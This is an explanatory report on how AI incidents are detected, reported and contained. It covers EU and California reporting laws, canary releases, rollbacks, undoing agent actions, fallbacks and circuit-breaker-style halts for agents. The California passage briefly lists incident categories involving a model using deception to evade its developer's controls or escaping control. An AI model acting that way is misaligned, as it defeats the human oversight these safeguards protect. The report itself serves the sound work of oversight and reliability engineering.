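Companies recognised crashes and blocked roads within minutes or hours, but took days or weeks to recognise mild losses of quality. Anthropic appears so often in the table because it published dates for faults that another company might have fixed quietly, so the table is weak evidence of which company monitors best. The table leaves out ChatGPT's gibberish in 2024 and the Wuhan stoppage because their delays are not public. It also leaves out failures that nobody noticed, which makes the typical delay look shorter than it is.

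### Why near misses rarely become shared warnings

A near miss at one company could warn the others. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but didn't, because of luck or a last safeguard. Near misses happen more often than disasters, and companies that pool their reports learn of one sooner. If a fault in a shared compiler causes one near miss per company per year, a company that relies on its own experience waits a year on average for the first, while ten companies that share their reports wait about five weeks.

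Companies do little of this sharing. A company that reports a near miss faces embarrassment and perhaps a lawsuit, while its competitors get most of the benefit. Engineers who fix an odd result before anyone complains may not think of it as an incident. Anthropic noticed in December 2024 that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most likely token, and described this publicly nine months later, after a related bug had made users' answers worse.

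Aviation had the same problem. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots did not get the warning.

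The Federal Aviation Administration responded with a national reporting programme, which NASA has run since 1976 as the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, controllers and mechanics voluntarily report problems, including those that harmed nobody. NASA, which has no power to punish them, removes identifying details and publishes the accounts in a database that anyone can search. Someone who breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

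AI companies have no comparable system, but the EU and California now require some incident reports.

| Scheme | What people or companies report | Deadline | Who can read the reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| US aviation, voluntary | Any safety problem, including near misses | 10 days for protection from penalties | Anyone, without names |
| EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
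| EU, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Serious incidents | 15 days; 10 for a death, 2 for disrupted critical infrastructure | Authorities |
| California, frontier models | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | State officials, who may pass them on |

The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to Holistic AI's *Article 113*. They include incident reporting for models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties a year later and sent its first requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

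The broader duty to report incidents, in Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, concerns "high-risk" systems such as those used in hiring, education and critical infrastructure. It was due to start in August 2026, but a law published on EUR-Lex postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* gives the new start dates for incident reports as 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Most of the Act, including Article 73, does not directly apply to cars, so a stalled fleet of robotaxis would fall mainly under vehicle law.

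Under one of the amendments, the AI Office will receive the incident reports for systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A single office could then notice that complaints from several countries have the same cause, which separate national authorities might miss.

The law is less suited to early warning. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), a notice about the draft guidance, names early detection of risks as one aim of Article 73. But an event counts as a serious incident only if it leads to harm, such as death, serious damage to health or property, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights, so near misses don't count. Under *Article 73*, the company must report once it has established a link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later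 than 15 days after it becomes aware of the incident. If the fault is silent, the company may take weeks to become aware, and the 15 days begin only then.

California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

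- unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury;
- harm from a "catastrophic risk";
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk must threaten death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. It must also arise in one of three ways: the model helps create a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. A compiler bug that put wrong doses into thousands of patients' records would not clearly fit any of these, even if people died, unless regulators treated it as a loss of control. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, amendments narrowed some categories to incidents that actually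 cause harm.

Neither law covers every serious event, even when the cause is not a technical fault. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California's law did not apply to a 2026 hack involving OpenAI. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, had to be reported in the EU, but that future incidents may not have to be.

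Other companies will also learn little from California's reports. Developers and members of the public submit them confidentially through a state portal, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. CalMatters (2025) reported that nobody can obtain them through a public records request, and that officials may redact trade secrets before sharing them with legislators. The state will publish a yearly summary, with the first due on 1 January 2027, but the law requires the state to anonymise and combine the reports. Confidentiality helps because people report more freely when they do not fear exposure. NASA's system also protects the people who report, but it publishes what happened, so an engineer elsewhere can look for the same fault, which a count of incidents would not allow.

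Public databases fill part of the gap. The AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository collect cases mainly from news reports and other public sources, and the OECD's monitor gathers incidents from the news. The OECD's definition of an "AI hazard", an event that could plausibly lead to harm, would include many near misses, but journalists can't report those that only a company's engineers know about. The European Commission's *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), the draft guidance on Article 73, is intended to follow the OECD's framework where possible.

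The databases are useful for learning what kinds of failure occur, but not how often. Pan and colleagues point out that calculating a failure rate requires a record of how much people used the system, as well as a count of incidents. A service with ten known failures in ten billion answers looks ten times worse in a database than one with a single failure in a hundred million, but its failure rate is a tenth as high. Pan and colleagues therefore want registries to publish a measure of use beside the incidents, such as the number of systems deployed, hours of work or calls to tools.

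## Limiting the damage when no warning comes

A company that can't foresee a fault can still limit how many people it reaches and how long it lasts. The damage is roughly the share of users exposed, times the share of their answers that go wrong, times the duration.

### Canary releases

In a *canary release*, a company applies a change to a small share of its traffic and compares the results with the rest. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a guide for engineers, describes a faulty version that fails 20% of requests. If it receives 5% of the traffic, only 1% of all requests fail. A rate that low could be mistaken for ordinary noise, so the company has to count failures in the two groups separately.

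If a new version spoils a share *f* of its answers, the chance of at least one bad answer in *n* requests is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

Anthropic's router misdirected 0.8% of requests in early August 2025. If every misdirected request gets a bad answer, *f* is 0.8%. A 95% chance of seeing a failure then takes about 373 requests if people recognise every bad answer, and about 37,000 if they recognise only one in a hundred. On a service with a million requests a day, a canary with 1% of the traffic receives 373 requests in under an hour and 37,000 in nearly four days.

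Even these figures assume that the old version never makes the same kind of mistake, so one bad answer is enough to raise suspicion. If the old version is wrong 10% of the time and the new one 10.8%, distinguishing them takes about 23,000 graded answers from each. Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* recommends canary releases for catching obvious harm, such as a fivefold rise in crashes, and considers the sample too small to detect subtle changes.

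The method seems to work well for such obvious harm. Davidovich and Chamley report in *Canary analysis* that the navigation app Waze estimates canaries can prevent a quarter of all its incidents, including most of those that users notice. The estimate is the company's own and covers conventional software. CrowdStrike's rule file of July 2024 would have been easy to catch this way, because it crashed the machines that received it.

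A canary can also miss a fault that depends on load. Suppose a new version queries a shared database twice per request instead of once, and the database can handle 50% more than its normal load. A 1% canary raises the load by 1%, which does no harm. The database fails only when more than half of the traffic has moved to the new version, and it then fails for users of the old version too. Google warns that a canary run at a quiet time of day is likely to miss this type of fault.

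A canary can also miss faults triggered by particular dates or rare inputs. A canary that runs for two hours on a Tuesday can't reveal a fault that takes effect at the end of the month. If one request in ten million triggers a fault, a canary of 10,000 requests has a 0.1% chance of including such a request. Running each canary for longer would help, but a team that releases daily would have to overlap week-long canaries. Google advises against overlapping them because their effects become hard to separate.

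Staged release also has to cover every change, including changes to settings and data files. Cloudflare released its software in stages but sent new settings and data files to its whole network within seconds. The oversized file spread this way in November 2025, and a faulty setting caused a second global outage on 5 December. Cloudflare has since built a system called Snapstone, which packages a setting or data file, releases it gradually and reverts it automatically if the network's health declines. The company says the November file would now affect only a small percentage of traffic.

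A gradual release would plausibly catch a file that crashes servers. But it would have caught the false bot scores that Cloudflare's older proxy gave in November only if somebody had chosen to monitor those scores.

### What a rollback has to restore

A *rollback* returns a system to its previous version or settings. Engineers can remove a fault this way without understanding it, as long as they know which change triggered it. When Anthropic reverted its sampling code in September 2025, the system stopped dropping the most likely tokens, although the underlying bug was in Google's compiler.

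The quickest way to return to an old version is to keep two complete installations, one serving users and one standing by. The company puts the new version on the standby and switches traffic to it, and can go back by reversing that change in the router. According to Google, this takes twice as many resources. For a large language model, it would require a second set of expensive chips, so a company may have to restore the old version gradually instead, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

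For an AI system, the "previous version" includes the weights, the system prompt, the settings, the compiler and serving software, and the data the model retrieves. If each of the five has changed once, there are 32 possible combinations of old and new parts. A company that made the changes one at a time has run only six. Reverting a single part can therefore create a system nobody has tested, such as an old model with a prompt written for the new one. The length limit Anthropic wrote for Opus 4.7, for instance, also made Opus 4.6 worse.

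Saving only the old weights would not help with many of the faults that occur in practice. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) examined 705 failures reported by users of open models and found that the main difficulties came from the software environment, configuration and deployment, not from the models. These users ran the models on their own equipment, so a large provider may have a different mix of problems.

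Some failures at large providers can't be fixed by a rollback. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), which covers incidents at Microsoft, found that infrastructure was the main cause of incidents in language-model services. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorts 156 serious incidents into failures of infrastructure, model configuration, the inference engine and operations. A rollback can fix a bad configuration or a bug in the engine, but not a broken network cable.

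### Actions that an agent can't take back

A rollback leaves past output in place, which matters more for AI agents than for chatbots because agents send messages, pay bills and delete files. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's own state, meaning its context and the information it has gathered, from the state of the outside world. Software can always restore the agent's state by cutting the recent text from its context. How much of the outside world it can restore depends on the action. Reading a file changes nothing, a payment may be refundable, and some actions have no practical remedy.

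If each action has an independent one-in-twenty chance of being irreversible, a run of fifty actions has about an 8% chance of being fully reversible (0.95 to the power 50).

The main technique for undoing actions comes from databases. For each step, the system prepares a *compensating action*, such as cancelling a booking, and after a failure it runs these actions in reverse order. *POLAR* (2026) describes two examples. SagaLLM has a language model write the compensating actions in advance, and STRATUS has a separate "undo agent" that keeps a list of everything done so far. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes rollback as the most demanding of its six ways to intervene in an agent's work. Rollback requires saved checkpoints and, for every tool that changes something, a way to reverse the change.

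Gaps in the list of actions that undo an agent's tool calls are dangerous. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) presents a program that logs each tool call before running it and, if an error occurs, looks up the action that undoes the call. If none is listed, the program treats the tool as having no side effects. If somebody forgot to register a payment tool, the agent could therefore report a successful rollback even though the payment had not been reversed.

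Restoring an agent to an earlier checkpoint can cause new harm. If the checkpoint predates a payment, the agent has no record of having paid and may pay again. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) mentions a system, ACRFence, that records irreversible effects to prevent such repetition.

Few agents have such protections. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep a memory between tasks, reports that rollback is the rarest capability and that even fewer systems can reverse payments or deletions. Most of the systems don't record which decisions relied on which stored fact, so if a fact turns out to be wrong, nobody can list the actions that need correcting.

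Stopping an irreversible action beforehand is safer. POLAR works out which steps would reverse a proposed action and rejects the action if it is too hard to undo. Such checks can also use the labels in MCP, a common standard for connecting models to tools, which lets a tool's maker mark it as read-only or destructive. But according to *Can You Undo It?*, the standard warns against trusting these labels unless their source is trustworthy. Strict rules also make agents less useful, since an agent that must ask a person before every email saves that person little time.

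### Four kinds of fallback

While engineers look for the fault, users need some other way to get their work done.

| Fallback | Helps against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Local control | A lost connection or failed remote service | Less information, and sometimes no safe action except a stop |
| Last good settings, or a simpler model | A bad update; too little capacity | Outdated or cruder answers |
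| Human staff | Most faults in the AI system | Low capacity |
| A second provider | Faults in the first provider's model or servers | Shared infrastructure, shared errors and limited spare capacity |

Local control would address the lost connection that the press reported in Wuhan, but only if the car can do something better than stop in its lane.

Falling back on older settings takes little effort, and Cloudflare now does this by default. If its software can't read a new file, it keeps using the last good one. If there is no usable old file, the company has decided in advance whether each product should "fail open" and let traffic through without the check, or "fail closed" and block it. For a bot filter, failing open is usually better, because a few extra bots do less harm than a website that is down. A hospital program that checks drug doses should probably fail closed and send prescriptions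 to a pharmacist.

When an AI system fails, the people who take over may be able to do only part of its work. Suppose an AI assistant answers 10,000 questions a day, and the company using it has twenty employees who can each answer sixty. They can handle 12% of the questions, so the company has to decide beforehand which ones to answer first.

People also need practice and tools that still work during an outage. Cloudflare's engineers reach their own systems through Cloudflare's products, so a large outage can lock them out when they need to fix it. The company has since created backup access for 18 key services and rehearsed using it with more than 200 employees on 7 April 2026.

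### When a second provider fails too

A second provider offers nearly the full capability of the first, but its independence is hard to verify. On the morning of 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages. Duke University's *AI* (2026), a status page for staff and students, first confirmed trouble with OpenAI's services and then with Claude. Anyone at Duke who switched from ChatGPT to Claude that morning might have gained nothing.

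OpenAI blamed its outage on a routing error that lasted from about 7:43 to 8:17 a.m. Pacific time, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). Anthropic reported an infrastructure issue that had ended by 9:16. SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, confirmed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis. It apologised to other firms that use its computers, according to Bell's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026).

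Anthropic may have been one of those firms. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, had reported in June that Anthropic was renting a SpaceX data centre for $1.25 billion a month. However, Xinhua notes that no public information confirms a common cause, and OpenAI's routing error looks like a separate fault. Even so, a customer who pays for both Claude and Grok as a precaution may be relying on one data-centre owner for both.

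Diversity protects against some faults better than others. A different serving stack was enough to avoid Claude's two chip-related bugs of 2025, but a different model helps less with questions that are hard for both models. Keeping a different model as a spare also takes more work, because the company has to adapt its prompts to both models, test every change twice and use the spare regularly. Otherwise it will discover during a failure that the spare no longer works.

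### Whether users overload the next service

A second provider might also fail because everyone switches to it at once. Suppose a large service carries 80% of the market's traffic and a small one carries 10%, and the small one can handle 1.5 times its normal load. If a tenth of the large service's traffic moves over, the small service's load rises by 80% and it fails too. Programs that switch automatically would make this worse, because they can all move within seconds and then retry.

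The best-known suspected case of one AI service's outage overloading others is from 4 June 2024, when ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity, an AI search service, were all down on the same morning. Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024) reports that Perplexity's site showed a message saying it was over capacity because of a surge in requests. DailyAI adds that searches for alternatives to ChatGPT had risen by 60%, and suggests that ChatGPT users overloaded the other services.

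The timing only partly supports this explanation. OpenAI says that part of its outage lasted from 7:14 to 10:07 a.m. Pacific time and was caused by a database that became unavailable under traffic surges from the company's own software. Claude was back by 9:10, and Perplexity returned at around the same time but still had intermittent trouble. If ChatGPT's users had overwhelmed the other two services, both would probably have struggled until ChatGPT returned, unless they added capacity or people gave up. Claude's error message was also about rendering its web page, not a lack of capacity.

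TechRadar (2025) noticed complaints about Perplexity and Claude during another ChatGPT outage in March 2025, but could only wonder whether there was a connection.

The evidence is firmer that an influx of users can bring down a rival. In early March 2026, Claude failed for several hours. Tom's Guide's *Claude crashes under 'unprecedented demand'* attributes the failure to a surge of new users. Many people were leaving ChatGPT in protest at OpenAI's agreement to put its models on American defence networks. ChatGPT was still working, and the boycott had been growing for days. A sudden outage would give a rival much less time to prepare.

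### Automatic halts in the stock market

After the crash of 6 May 2010, American regulators introduced automatic price limits for individual shares. Under a rule called Limit Up-Limit Down, which took effect in 2013, each share may trade only within a band around its average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies, the band is normally 5% in either direction. If the average is $100, nobody can buy or sell below $95 or above $105. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

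Separate *circuit breakers* cover the whole market. If the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, all American share trading stops for 15 minutes, and it stops again at 13%. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. These halts don't require a forecast, and they give people time to check their data and programs and buyers time to return.

The bands prevent the most absurd results of 2010, such as shares selling for a cent, because exchanges can't carry out trades outside them. The pauses have a more mixed record. On 24 August 2015, a sharp fall at the opening set off nearly 1,300 of them in about 470 shares and funds. Many of these were exchange-traded funds, whose prices should follow the value of the shares they hold. Each pause followed the rule, but with some of those shares also paused, traders found it hard to work out what a fund was worth, and some funds sold for far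 less than their holdings.

The market-wide breaker stopped trading on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The index did not go on to fall 13% on any of those days. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the pauses helped, because nobody can observe what would have happened without them.

Similar breakers worked much worse in China in January 2016. The rules there paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after 7%. On 7 January, the market reached both limits within half an hour of opening, and regulators suspended the system the next day. The limits were so close together that traders had reason to sell quickly after the first pause, before the second limit closed the market. A halt that traders expect may therefore speed up the fall it is meant to stop.

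### What a halt for AI agents would have to measure

Exchanges halt trading based on the price, a single number that they can all see almost immediately. There is no equivalent measure for AI agents, and the nearest substitute may be the rate at which they take actions that are hard to undo, such as making payments, deleting data and sending messages to outsiders.

Suppose a company's agents normally delete 400 records an hour. If the deletions are independent, the hourly count varies by about 20 by chance, so a limit of 500 an hour would seldom stop the agents by mistake. A faulty prompt that doubles the rate would reach the limit after about 38 minutes, with about 250 unwanted deletions. A limit on shorter periods would stop the agents sooner but cause more false stops, especially since agents often delete records in batches.

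Such a limit can't detect an agent that makes the usual number of payments to the wrong accounts. Catching that requires checking what the actions contain, and the graders that do the checking may make the same mistakes as the agents. A useful halt would probably also depend on how many agents make the same unusual change at once, and how often one agent's error leads to errors in others. To measure how errors spread, the company would have to log which agent's output each action relied on, and the survey of always-on agents suggests that few systems do so.

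Somebody also needs the authority to stop the agents. An exchange can halt every trade in a share, but a company can halt only its own agents. If a fault in a shared model affects a thousand companies slightly, the rise at each company may be too small to reach its limit. The model's provider could see the total across companies, but might not see what the agents do with the model's answers.

Stopping everything can also do harm. The robotaxis that stopped in traffic are one example, and an agent halted between two steps could leave money withdrawn from one account but not yet paid into another. It would usually be safer to let agents finish or reverse their current step, and then to block new irreversible actions while still letting them read and draft.

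### Slow releases and urgent patches

Gradual release conflicts with the need to fix security flaws quickly. Cloudflare built a system that applies changes to settings instantly because it sometimes has to react to threats within seconds. According to InfoQ (2026), the changes that led to its two outages in late 2025 were meant to improve security or bot detection. The company has concluded that it rarely needs such speed.

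A rough calculation shows when releasing a security patch gradually is worth the delay. Suppose the patch has a 1% chance of breaking the service, an attack through the unpatched flaw would do equal damage, and a gradual release would avoid 95% of the damage from a bad patch. The gradual release is then worthwhile as long as the added chance of an attack stays below 0.95%. If that chance is 0.5% a day, the release can take almost two days. If attackers are already using the flaw and the chance is 5% a day, it can take only about four and a half hours. These limits are slightly too short because the calculation counts every user as unprotected until the last one has the patch.

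Staged releases can still be frequent. Google points out that frequent releases contain fewer changes each, which makes them easier to reverse. One Cloudflare service began more than 50 staged releases in one week. A company that saves up a month of changes for one large release may be unable to tell which change caused a fault.

The order in which customers receive a change also matters. In that same service, which runs customers' own programs, Cloudflare sends changes to its free customers first and moves more slowly with its most critical customers. This protects those with the most to lose if a new feature is faulty, but the same order would leave them exposed the longest when the change is a security patch.
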